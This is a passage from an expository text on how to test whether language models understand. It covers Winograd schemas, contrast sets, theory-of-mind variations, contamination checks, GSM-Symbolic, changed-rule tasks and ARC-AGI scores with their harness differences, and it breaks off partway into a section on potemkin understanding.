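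Getting both questions in a pair right is stronger evidence of understanding than getting two unrelated questions right, although related questions often make a run of correct answers look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the cue-follower strays from its cue in one answer out of twenty. To get a whole pair right, it has to follow the cue on one question and stray on the other, where the cue is misleading. The probability of this is 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 5 per cent. The subject that understands gets the whole pair right about 90 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 19. Treating the answers as two unrelated successes would give a ratio of 1.9 × 1.9, or about 3.6.

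### The Winograd schema

The best-known paired test for machines is about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", it means the suitcase. Only this word, which the test's designers call the special word, differs between the two versions, so a subject that always chooses the nearest noun will be right about one and wrong about the other. People seem to choose correctly by knowing that one thing won't fit inside another if the first is too big or the second too small.

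Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2010. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains a pair about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit. In one sentence they refuse because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated violence. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions a schema has to meet. Changing one word must change the answer, the sentences must be so natural that a reader wouldn't notice any ambiguity, and the changed word must not give away the answer by itself.

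This last requirement rules out two kinds of schema. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", a subject only needs to know that pills can't be pregnant. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow]", a subject only needs to have seen "racecar" and "fast" together often enough. Trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so neither shortcut should work for the schema about them.

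The testers planned to draw one sentence at random from each pair and ask, for example, what was too large. Any cue shared by both sentences then has a 50 per cent chance of giving the right answer. This removes the advantage of following the cue, but a machine that follows it has the same expected score as one that guesses at random. Asking both questions, in separate sessions, would have distinguished the two machines.

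Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of the published ones in the summer of 2010, at a steady three an hour. He abandoned "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]" because people speak of foolish mistakes far more often than of foolish books. The standard collection has only 285 sentences.

Some researchers doubted the plan from the start. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would look for "clever tricks" to solve this narrow problem without making progress on understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the problem.

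For several years no system did well on the Winograd Schema Challenge. It ran as a competition only once, in 2016, with 60 pronoun questions taken mostly from books, and the best of the six systems got 58 per cent. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first better-than-chance result on the 285 sentences came in 2018, at 57.1 per cent. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent on the first 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1 per cent. People score about 95 per cent. The successful systems were language models, which their makers had usually trained further on similar pronoun questions.

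Part of the explanation is that some schemas broke the rules because word statistics were enough to solve them. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. Roofs are often repaired and trees seldom are. Critics found 37 such sentences among the 273. But a system that solved all 37 and guessed at the rest would score only about 57 per cent, so these associations alone can't explain a score of 90 per cent. Yanai Elazar and colleagues also blamed lax scoring and the leakage of knowledge from enormous training texts. When they corrected for these problems, the models' scores fell considerably.

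Davis and his co-authors concluded that their challenge was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They thought their main mistake was assuming that a machine had to solve the schemas the way people do. They also admitted that the schemas covered few topics, with only one about people's beliefs about other people's beliefs and hardly any about crafts such as knitting. They had decided not to ask for explanations, which are hard to mark, but models that pick the right noun often can't pick the right reason for it.

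The pairing worked, because a system that gets 90 per cent of these sentences right has to be using the special word together with the rest of the sentence. We can't tell from the score whether the system has learned something about sizes and containers that it could also use when packing a suitcase or reading a story about one. The evidence that the models lacked common sense came mostly from their blunders on other tasks, so it applies only to models of 2022 and earlier. A tester would have to collect such evidence again for later models.

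### Altering an existing test

Writing schemas from nothing is slow, and most tests already have questions that someone could alter. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that the people who build a test also make small changes to some of its questions, usually so that the right answer changes. A contrast set is a question x together with near neighbours of this kind:

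C(x) ⊆ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here y′ is the correct answer to the altered question x′, d measures how different two questions are, and ε is a small limit on that difference. In practice, experts judged what counted as small. A model is consistent on a set only if it answers the original and every altered version correctly. This extends the pair score to larger groups.

One set starts with a negative film review that admits the film has many gags but complains that it never connects with its audience. In the altered version the gags are hilarious and the connection is deep, so the verdict becomes positive, while the film, the director and most of the wording stay the same. Such pairs are useful because test questions written by the same people tend to share accidental regularities. In a well-known set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" almost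 never appears where the answer is yes. A model can learn that regularity in training and use it to score higher on the test.

Gardner and colleagues altered questions from ten tests. They also checked how well people did on four of the tests. The scores below are out of 100.

| Test | Model, original | Model, altered | Model, whole sets | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
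| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (is an argument for or against a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The film reviews were hardly any harder for people after the change, so the model's drop of nearly ten points reflects a real weakness. On Quoref, people also lost almost seven points, so some of the model's fifteen-point loss may be due to harder questions.

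The clearest case of cue-following came from a program that analyses grammar. It had to decide whether the phrase beginning "with" describes the eating or the spaghetti in sentences such as "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The program was right about 65 per cent of the original sentences and 46 per cent of the altered ones. If its errors on the two had been unrelated, it would have got both sentences right in about 30 per cent of pairs, but it did so in 17 per cent. It usually attached the phrase to the same word whatever the phrase contained. The program scored 95.7 per cent on a standard grammar benchmark, where this fault was barely visible.

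These results date from 2020 and provide little evidence about current models, but Gardner and colleagues' warning about interpreting good scores is still relevant. They call the evidence from contrast sets purely negative, since a failure shows that a model has some part of the task wrong, while a success shows only that it handled the alterations somebody thought of.

CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, combines altered questions with simple ones written from scratch. It is based on the common software engineering practice of testing programs without looking at the code. For each ability, such as handling negation, the tester uses up to three types of test. The examples here come from the November 2019 version of Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

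| Type | Example | Prediction | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple questions with known answers | "I didn't love the food" | Negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance: a change that shouldn't matter | Replacing Cuba with Canada in a message to an airline | Same verdict | 20.8% |
| Directional: a change with a predictable effect | Adding "You are lame" to such a message | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

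The invariance and directional tests are easier to prepare because they need no marked answers. The tester only compares the tool's two outputs with each other. However, a tool that labelled every message neutral would pass both tests. It would fail the minimum functionality test, which checks outputs against marked answers.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a language model that was 91.3 per cent accurate at recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. It failed on every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which differ in meaning, and on every pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which mean the same thing. Such pairs were evidently too rare in the original test to lower the average much.

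### Popcorn, chocolate and false beliefs

The most disputed use of altered questions is in tests of theory of mind. In one standard false-belief task, Sam finds a closed bag full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". She reads the label, and the subject must infer that she will believe the bag contains chocolate.

Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, gave forty tasks like this to language models. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), he reported that a GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-olds, and that the newer GPT-3.5 solved more. He suggested that models might have acquired the ability as a by-product of learning to use language.

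*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) makes four changes to each of two of Kosinski's stories. Ullman asked GPT-3.5 to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" and recorded the probability of each next word. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent. The probability was 97 per cent when a trusted friend had told Sam about the popcorn, and 87 per cent when Sam had filled the bag and written the misleading label herself.

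In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. But it also gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark, after both men had left and returned, would think the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself. Ullman suspected that the model had learned from many similar stories that people look for an object where it isn't.

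He argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with understanding 99 per cent of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it had memorised the small ones. He was right about failures that a rival explanation predicts. But a subject may also have merely slipped, so the tester needs several altered questions of the same kind before concluding that it relied on memory.

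Ullman's alterations also need to be used alongside the original stories. Nearly all of them make "popcorn" or the cat's true location the right answer, so a machine that always named the real contents or location would do well on them without considering Sam. Kosinski (2023) addressed this in a revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, by adding three true-belief controls to each story and requiring a model to get all of them right. The table shows how three simple rules would do on the popcorn story, with their mistakes in bold.

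| What happens to Sam | Right answer | Repeat the label | Name the contents | Assume she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads "chocolate" on the closed bag | Chocolate | Chocolate | **Popcorn** | Chocolate |
| She looks inside, then reads "chocolate" | Popcorn | **Chocolate** | Popcorn | **Chocolate** |
| She reads a correct label, "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn | **Chocolate** |
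| She reads "chocolate", then believes a cousin who tells her it's popcorn | Popcorn | **Chocolate** | Popcorn | **Chocolate** |

Every rule fails on at least one prompt, so none of them solves the task. Kosinski also ran all four versions with the two foods swapped, in case a model was biased towards the word "chocolate", and asked about both the contents and the belief each time. A model therefore had to complete sixteen prompts correctly to solve one task.

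GPT-3.5 models now solved 20 per cent of the tasks, less than a third of their predecessor's score under the old rules, although Kosinski had revised the stories as well as the scoring. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent. A score of 20 per cent doesn't necessarily mean a poor grasp of the stories, because the requirement is so strict. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 90 per cent of the prompts right would solve only about one task in five. Kosinski compares GPT-4 with six-year-olds in past studies, but those children had not taken his tasks, so this comparison is much less secure than the one between models.

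Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, credit Kosinski with excluding simple rules of thumb as an explanation, but want tests of other explanations, such as learned associations. Ullman would not be persuaded even by a model that passed every variation. He thinks it is reasonable to ask, as Block did, what sort of process produced the answers, and that a test can be valid for children without being valid for a machine trained on vastly more text.

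### When a change does more than intended

Some of Ullman's altered stories have no clear right answer. In one, Sam can't see into the bag and can't read. The model still answered "chocolate", which is wrong, but "popcorn" would be no better, because Sam has no reason to believe the bag contains either one.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories of this kind to people as well. People and models both scored close to 100 per cent on ordinary false-belief stories, even when the stories were new. GPT models did badly on the altered ones, as Ullman had found, but a sample of 757 people also failed half of the alterations. These people can presumably still reason about beliefs, so a tester should try altered questions on people before counting a machine's failures against it.

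Altering an input can also make the test depend on a second ability. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about seeing and still keep track of who believes what. The failure is evidence against the claim that the model understands everyday stories, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it keeps track of beliefs.

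In the same study by Strachan and colleagues, alterations to a test corrected both an apparent success and an apparent failure. In one story from the faux pas test, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. The subject has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Meta's LLaMA2-70B got nearly everything right and beat the human participants, whereas GPT-4 scored below them. But the right answer to this question was "no" in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would get full marks.

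The researchers therefore wrote three versions of some new stories, in which the speaker seemed to know, seemed not to know, or gave no hint either way. They asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. People's answers shifted with the hints, and so did GPT-4's. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ reliably between the stories that implied knowledge and those that gave no hint, so its earlier score had overstated its ability. In nearly all of its earlier errors, GPT-4 had said that the story didn't give enough information. It made no such errors when the original question was reworded to ask for the more likely answer, which suggests that it had been reluctant to commit to an answer rather than unable to follow the story.

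All of these scores come from models available by late 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from July, still cites GPT-4 when it reports that models don't always handle reworded stories about what one person thinks another believes. The old failures are not evidence that a 2026 model would fail. Passing Ullman's eight stories would also be weak evidence of understanding, because they have been online since 2023 and may be in the model's training data.

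Ullman declined to publish a program for generating more variations, because a model trained on its output could pass without anyone learning what it had understood. He also apologised in a footnote that his paper had probably made testing harder for others later. Davis took the simpler precaution of keeping private the sixty Winograd schemas he wrote in 2015.

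## Using inputs the system has not met

Davis kept his sixty schemas private because a question is much weaker evidence of understanding once a machine may have read the answer. Levesque looked for questions that nobody had answered in writing, such as whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone has wondered about this, but a person who knows that crocodiles have short legs and steeplechases have high fences can work out that the answer is no.

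Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, asked what we learn when cheap tricks produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. He thought the science of AI should study intelligent behaviour itself and what it depends on, not the semblance. Asking a question nobody has answered before defeats the simplest trick, finding an existing answer and repeating it, but other tricks still work. A program that answers "no" whenever it finds no record of something happening will be right when asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Asking about a gazelle as well exposes that program, because a gazelle could probably clear the fences, but nobody has a record of one doing so in a race.

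The crocodile question has been in print for more than a decade, so it no longer counts as new. Ensuring that a question is new is harder with language models than with schoolchildren. A teacher knows roughly which textbooks a class has read and can write an exam question that isn't in them. The makers of a language model rarely publish its training text, so a tester can seldom be certain that a question isn't in it.

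### What can be new about an input

An input can be new in several ways, and each way excludes a different rival explanation.

| What is new | Example | Excluded | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | The kiwi problem with different numbers | A stored answer to this question | A routine for questions of this type |
| The rule | Adding in base 9 | A routine that works only in base 10 | Separate practice in base 9 |
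| The type of task | A game unlike any published one, with no instructions | Practice on tasks of this type | Practice on something similar that the tester overlooked |

How new the inputs must be depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is only that a subject can add long numbers, new numbers are enough, because adding them requires only a reliable routine. If the claim is that the subject understands why the routine works, the tester has to change a condition the routine depends on. If the claim is that the subject can learn whatever an unfamiliar task requires, the test has to use an unfamiliar type of task.

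### Finding and avoiding contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The direct way to find it is to search that data for the test questions. This requires access to the data, and a search for matching words will miss translated or reworded questions.

A tester without access can compare scores on the published questions with scores on new ones of the same kind. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share c of a published test, and can work out the answers to a share s of any questions like these. Its expected score on the published test is then

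published score = c + (1 − c)s

and its expected score on new questions is just s. Rearranging gives

c = (published score − new score) ÷ (1 − new score)

A model that scores 72 per cent on the published test and 60 per cent on new questions would have stored 0.12 ÷ 0.40, or 30 per cent, of the published answers. This assumes that both sets are equally hard. If the new questions are slightly harder, a model that has stored no answers will appear to have stored some.

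Testers mostly try to avoid the problem in one of three ways. The first is to never publish the questions. But a commercial model usually runs on its maker's computers, so each test sends the secret questions there. Outside researchers also can't check a secret test for mistakes.

Testers can also write questions after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. But a new question may just reword an old one, and a model that can search the web may find the answer. The questions also may not be new to later models, whose training text may include them.

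The third way is to generate questions from a template, a question with blanks for the names and numbers. A program can produce new questions on the day of the test. But the steps needed to answer them stay the same, so a model that has learned the template will answer correctly with any numbers. If the program is public, a model's makers can also train on its output, as Ullman feared.

### New numbers in familiar problems

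The best-known test of this third kind starts from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 arithmetic questions for schoolchildren. Another team had already written a private set of similar questions, GSM1K, to check whether models were too well adapted to the original, but other researchers couldn't use it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the original test questions into templates in *GSM-Symbolic*, the Apple study that contains Oliver's kiwis. They restricted the numbers so that, for example, a division would come out whole, and kept them close to the original ranges. Each template produced 50 versions, making 50 tests of 100 questions each.

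Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. Scores varied from one test to another, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, although the questions took the same steps to solve. Twenty-one models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical new set. They suggested contamination as one explanation. The difference between original and new questions was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

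They found this variation striking and said nobody would expect it from a schoolchild who genuinely understood mathematics. In 2025 Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov criticised the statistics behind such conclusions in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. A short calculation shows why the variation is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose that a child has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, and that slips on different questions are independent. The standard deviation of her score on 100 questions, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

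√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Over 50 such tests, her best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The gaps of 12 and 15 points are smaller than this. The models always chose the most probable next token, so changes in names or numbers must have caused the variation. But a child who slips on one question in five would vary at least as much.

The higher scores on the original questions are also weaker evidence of memorisation than they seem. With the same standard deviation of 4 points, a single model would need to score about 8 points above its average before chance became an unlikely explanation. The results of the 25 models can't be treated as independent either, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to contain slightly easier numbers than the new versions, nearly every model would do better on them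 without having memorised anything. Only if the models were independent would the chance of 21 or more scoring above their averages by luck be as low as about 1 in 2,200.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions longer by adding conditions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24, and the longest also takes 25 per cent off any bill over $10, which brings it to $18. Accuracy fell by more with each added condition. They took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns, although they noted that an extra condition doesn't always add exactly one step. People also make more mistakes in longer calculations, so a comparison with people would have helped.

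The effect of irrelevant details is harder to dismiss, because the drops in accuracy are too large to be due to chance. Remarks like the one about the small kiwis cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65 per cent, and the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the stronger models, also fell significantly.

A model might use an irrelevant number because school problems rarely include useless facts, which makes it reasonable to assume that every number matters. To check this, the researchers gave models eight worked examples before each question. In one version, the examples repeated the same problem with different numbers and no irrelevant remark. In another, they were different problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant remark. Llama-3-8B did no better with the second kind of example and Phi-3 did slightly worse, so that assumption does not fully explain these two models' errors. Some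 other models improved considerably after seeing the same problem worked out, which suggests that they were already able to ignore the remark but did not do so without the examples.

### A familiar skill under a changed rule

Changing the numbers in a problem does not change the method needed to solve it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) instead changes a rule in tasks that models did well. It describes a task as a function f_w that turns an input into an output under background conditions w. For addition, w includes the number base. When w changes, a subject should do about as well as before if its method is general, and worse if its method depends on the usual conditions.

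In base 9, for example, the digits stop at 8, so nine is written 10. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the 7 and the 2 make nine, so the person adding writes 0 and carries 1. The 2, the 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100. The steps are the ones taught in school, but a memorised table of base-10 sums gives the wrong answer.

A model might fail such a sum because it ignored the instruction about base 9, not because it can't carry digits in that base. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question to each task, to check that the model had taken in the new rule. These are four of their eleven tasks:

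| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Which number comes next? |
| Run a Python program | Lists start at position 0 | Lists start at position 1 | Pick an item from a simple list |
| Decide whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting positions | Knights and bishops swap places | Where do these pieces start? |
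| Write code that draws an object | Upright | Upside down or rotated | Add a line at the top of the picture |

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2 all did substantially worse under the changed rules, and in arithmetic some fell from nearly perfect scores to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the checks that it had understood the instruction, so most of its failures did not come from missing it. When asked to draw an upside-down house with an extra line as a check, it put the line in the right place but drew the house upright.

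Every model did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so they probably appear more in the training text. A rival explanation based on practice predicts this pattern. Giving GPT-4 up to sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap between bases but didn't close it.

On most tasks, though, the models still did better than chance under the changed rules, and models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones. A subject with no general method wouldn't produce this pattern. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recitation can coexist, and that ordinary tests are still useful.

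They also admitted that a changed rule may make a task harder for everyone. For example, a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then shift it, which takes an extra step. They hypothesised that people given enough time could adapt to the new rules, but did not measure this. The test can also overestimate understanding, because the training text may include some of the "new" conditions, such as upside-down drawings.

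Both studies are dated, since they describe models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have had some success with questions that nobody had answered. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. This is the company's own claim, but a correct proof of an open problem can't be a stored answer. A tester would still need fresh items to measure how often the same model is misled by details like the small kiwis.

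### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC tests to give systems problems they have not met before. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the subject gets a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a pattern before and after a change. It has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps some puzzles hidden, so memorised answers don't help.

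Even when the test puzzles are hidden, a system can practise on similar ones. The winners of the 2025 competition scored 24.03 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that they made heavy use of synthetic data (practice material generated by a program). By then, commercial models had also seen puzzles like these. Testers usually give language models the grids as numbers, each representing a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, reports that models trained on ARC data used the right colours although nobody had mentioned them. A search for copied puzzles would miss this kind of contamination, because the models had picked up the format.

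In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's winning competition entry, running without internet access, reached 91.25 per cent on hidden puzzles, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Three other teams passed 85 per cent. These systems must have worked out rules that they hadn't been given. But entrants had spent years preparing for this one type of puzzle, so their scores are weak evidence of how the systems would handle a different type.

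### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple computer games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), at each step the subject gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to sixteen colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. The subject has to act to learn the rules, which the earlier puzzles didn't require.

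A subject that finishes a level by trying everything gets little credit, because the score compares the number of actions it used with the number used by people who were also playing for the first time. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

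The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, but an average person would not necessarily score 100 per cent, because the baseline for each level excludes people who failed it. OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a lower figure for humans, but the way the foundation calculates the baseline makes a figure well below 100 plausible.

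Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score for a frontier model on the hidden games was about 0.5 per cent at the release in March, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent by July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. A language model has no memory between requests, so it can use information from earlier requests only if the harness sends it again.

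In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was playing so badly and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

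The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that the model's maker designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for Astra on the hidden games, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

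| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous figures therefore come from different settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent. With the Provider Adapter, more reasoning made hardly any difference, probably because the model could build on what it had already worked out.

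The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models from different makers on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its maker intended it to have. It seems the fairer test of whether Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, since a person who lost her train of thought after every move would also play badly, and the Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

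Comparisons between models still have to use the same harness for every model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 and Astra 62.7, which is still a very large improvement for a few months.

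Outside teams have reported high scores with their own harnesses. Zeng and colleagues got about 99 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. They measured this themselves on the public games, which anyone can study while building a harness. They also used the second model to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Their score shows how much a harness can contribute, but it isn't comparable with a score on hidden games.

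### How far a high score reaches

Astra's result firmly rules out some rival explanations. The games were hidden, and a program that pressed buttons at random would need far too many actions. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and the remaining steps of a plan, in a shorthand it made up while playing. One would expect this from a subject that had worked out how a game operates, and ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation.

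The foundation also says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. Unlike much of what people have to learn, the games are small, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

Scores on any published type of task also call for caution, because makers can train their models on similar tasks even when the test tasks are hidden. In March, games like these were new to the models and their makers. By September, the makers had had six months to train models on the public games or imitations of them. A model trained on thousands of similar games might score as well as one that was better at unfamiliar tasks in general.

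Results announced in December don't settle the matter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores for commercial models:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These figures come from a news report, not directly from the foundation. If they are right, the harness matters even more for Gemini than for Astra, and Claude has the best Standard score. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a system that scored 72.56 per cent and can run offline. Testing such a system doesn't require sending hidden games to a company's computers, so that kind of leak is easier to rule out.

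The ARC Prize Foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The earliest scores, from before anyone has practised on these tasks, will be the most useful for judging how models handle an unfamiliar type of task, provided that the harness lets the models remember what they have already tried.

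## Choosing which outputs count

A person who has worked out the rule of a new ARC puzzle can fill in the missing grid, put the rule into words, say whether someone else's grid follows it, correct one that doesn't, and invent another example. Most tests require only one of these outputs. A subject that lacks the claimed understanding may succeed at one kind of output and fail at another, so the choice of output affects which rival explanations a success can rule out.

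### What each kind of output excludes

English-speaking schools usually teach the haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. A tester could ask about it in at least seven ways:

| Output | Example | Excludes | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking an option | Which of these four poems is a haiku? | Random guessing, over many questions | Cues in the options |
| Defining | What is a haiku? | Guessing | A memorised definition |
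| Classifying | Is this new poem a haiku? | A definition the subject can't apply | Guessing, which is right half the time, or a surface cue |
| Producing an example | Write a haiku about a parking fine | Guessing | A stored poem, or only the easiest kind of example |
| Editing | Change one line to make this poem a haiku | A stored poem | A routine repair that works on most faults |
| Explaining an answer | Why isn't this poem a haiku? | A right answer from someone who can't give a reason | A reason made up afterwards |
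| Agreeing with an earlier answer | In a new session: is this (the subject's own poem) a haiku? | Answers that vary at random | A consistent mistake |

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to mark, but the options themselves can also influence a subject's answer. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reports a study of 11 language models in which just reordering the options could affect performance.

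Asking for an example gives the subject no options to pick from, but lets it choose an easy case. Someone who knew a single haiku by heart could recite it every time they were asked for one. Asking for a haiku about a parking fine prevents this, but each added condition gives the subject another way to fail.

People who can write a decent haiku can nearly always recognise one, so good work by a person is usually strong evidence of understanding. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposed that generative models differ from people in this respect, and that their ability to produce text and images may not depend on a matching ability to understand them. The paper's experiments supported this overall, with some variation between tasks. Science News describes research of this kind, in which GPT-4 and other models had to answer questions about AI-generated text. These models are now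 old, but the method is still good. Turing's examiner also used it when he questioned the witness about its own sonnet.

### Keystone sets and potemkins

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually conclude that the pupil understands what a haiku is. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what justifies this inference and whether it works for machines.

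They start with the set X of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f : X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The human set, F_h, contains every interpretation that a person might have, and the machine set, F_l, contains every interpretation that a language model might have.

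Nobody can check a pupil's answers on the whole of X. But people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways, so a few well-chosen questions may be enough. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which this holds:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

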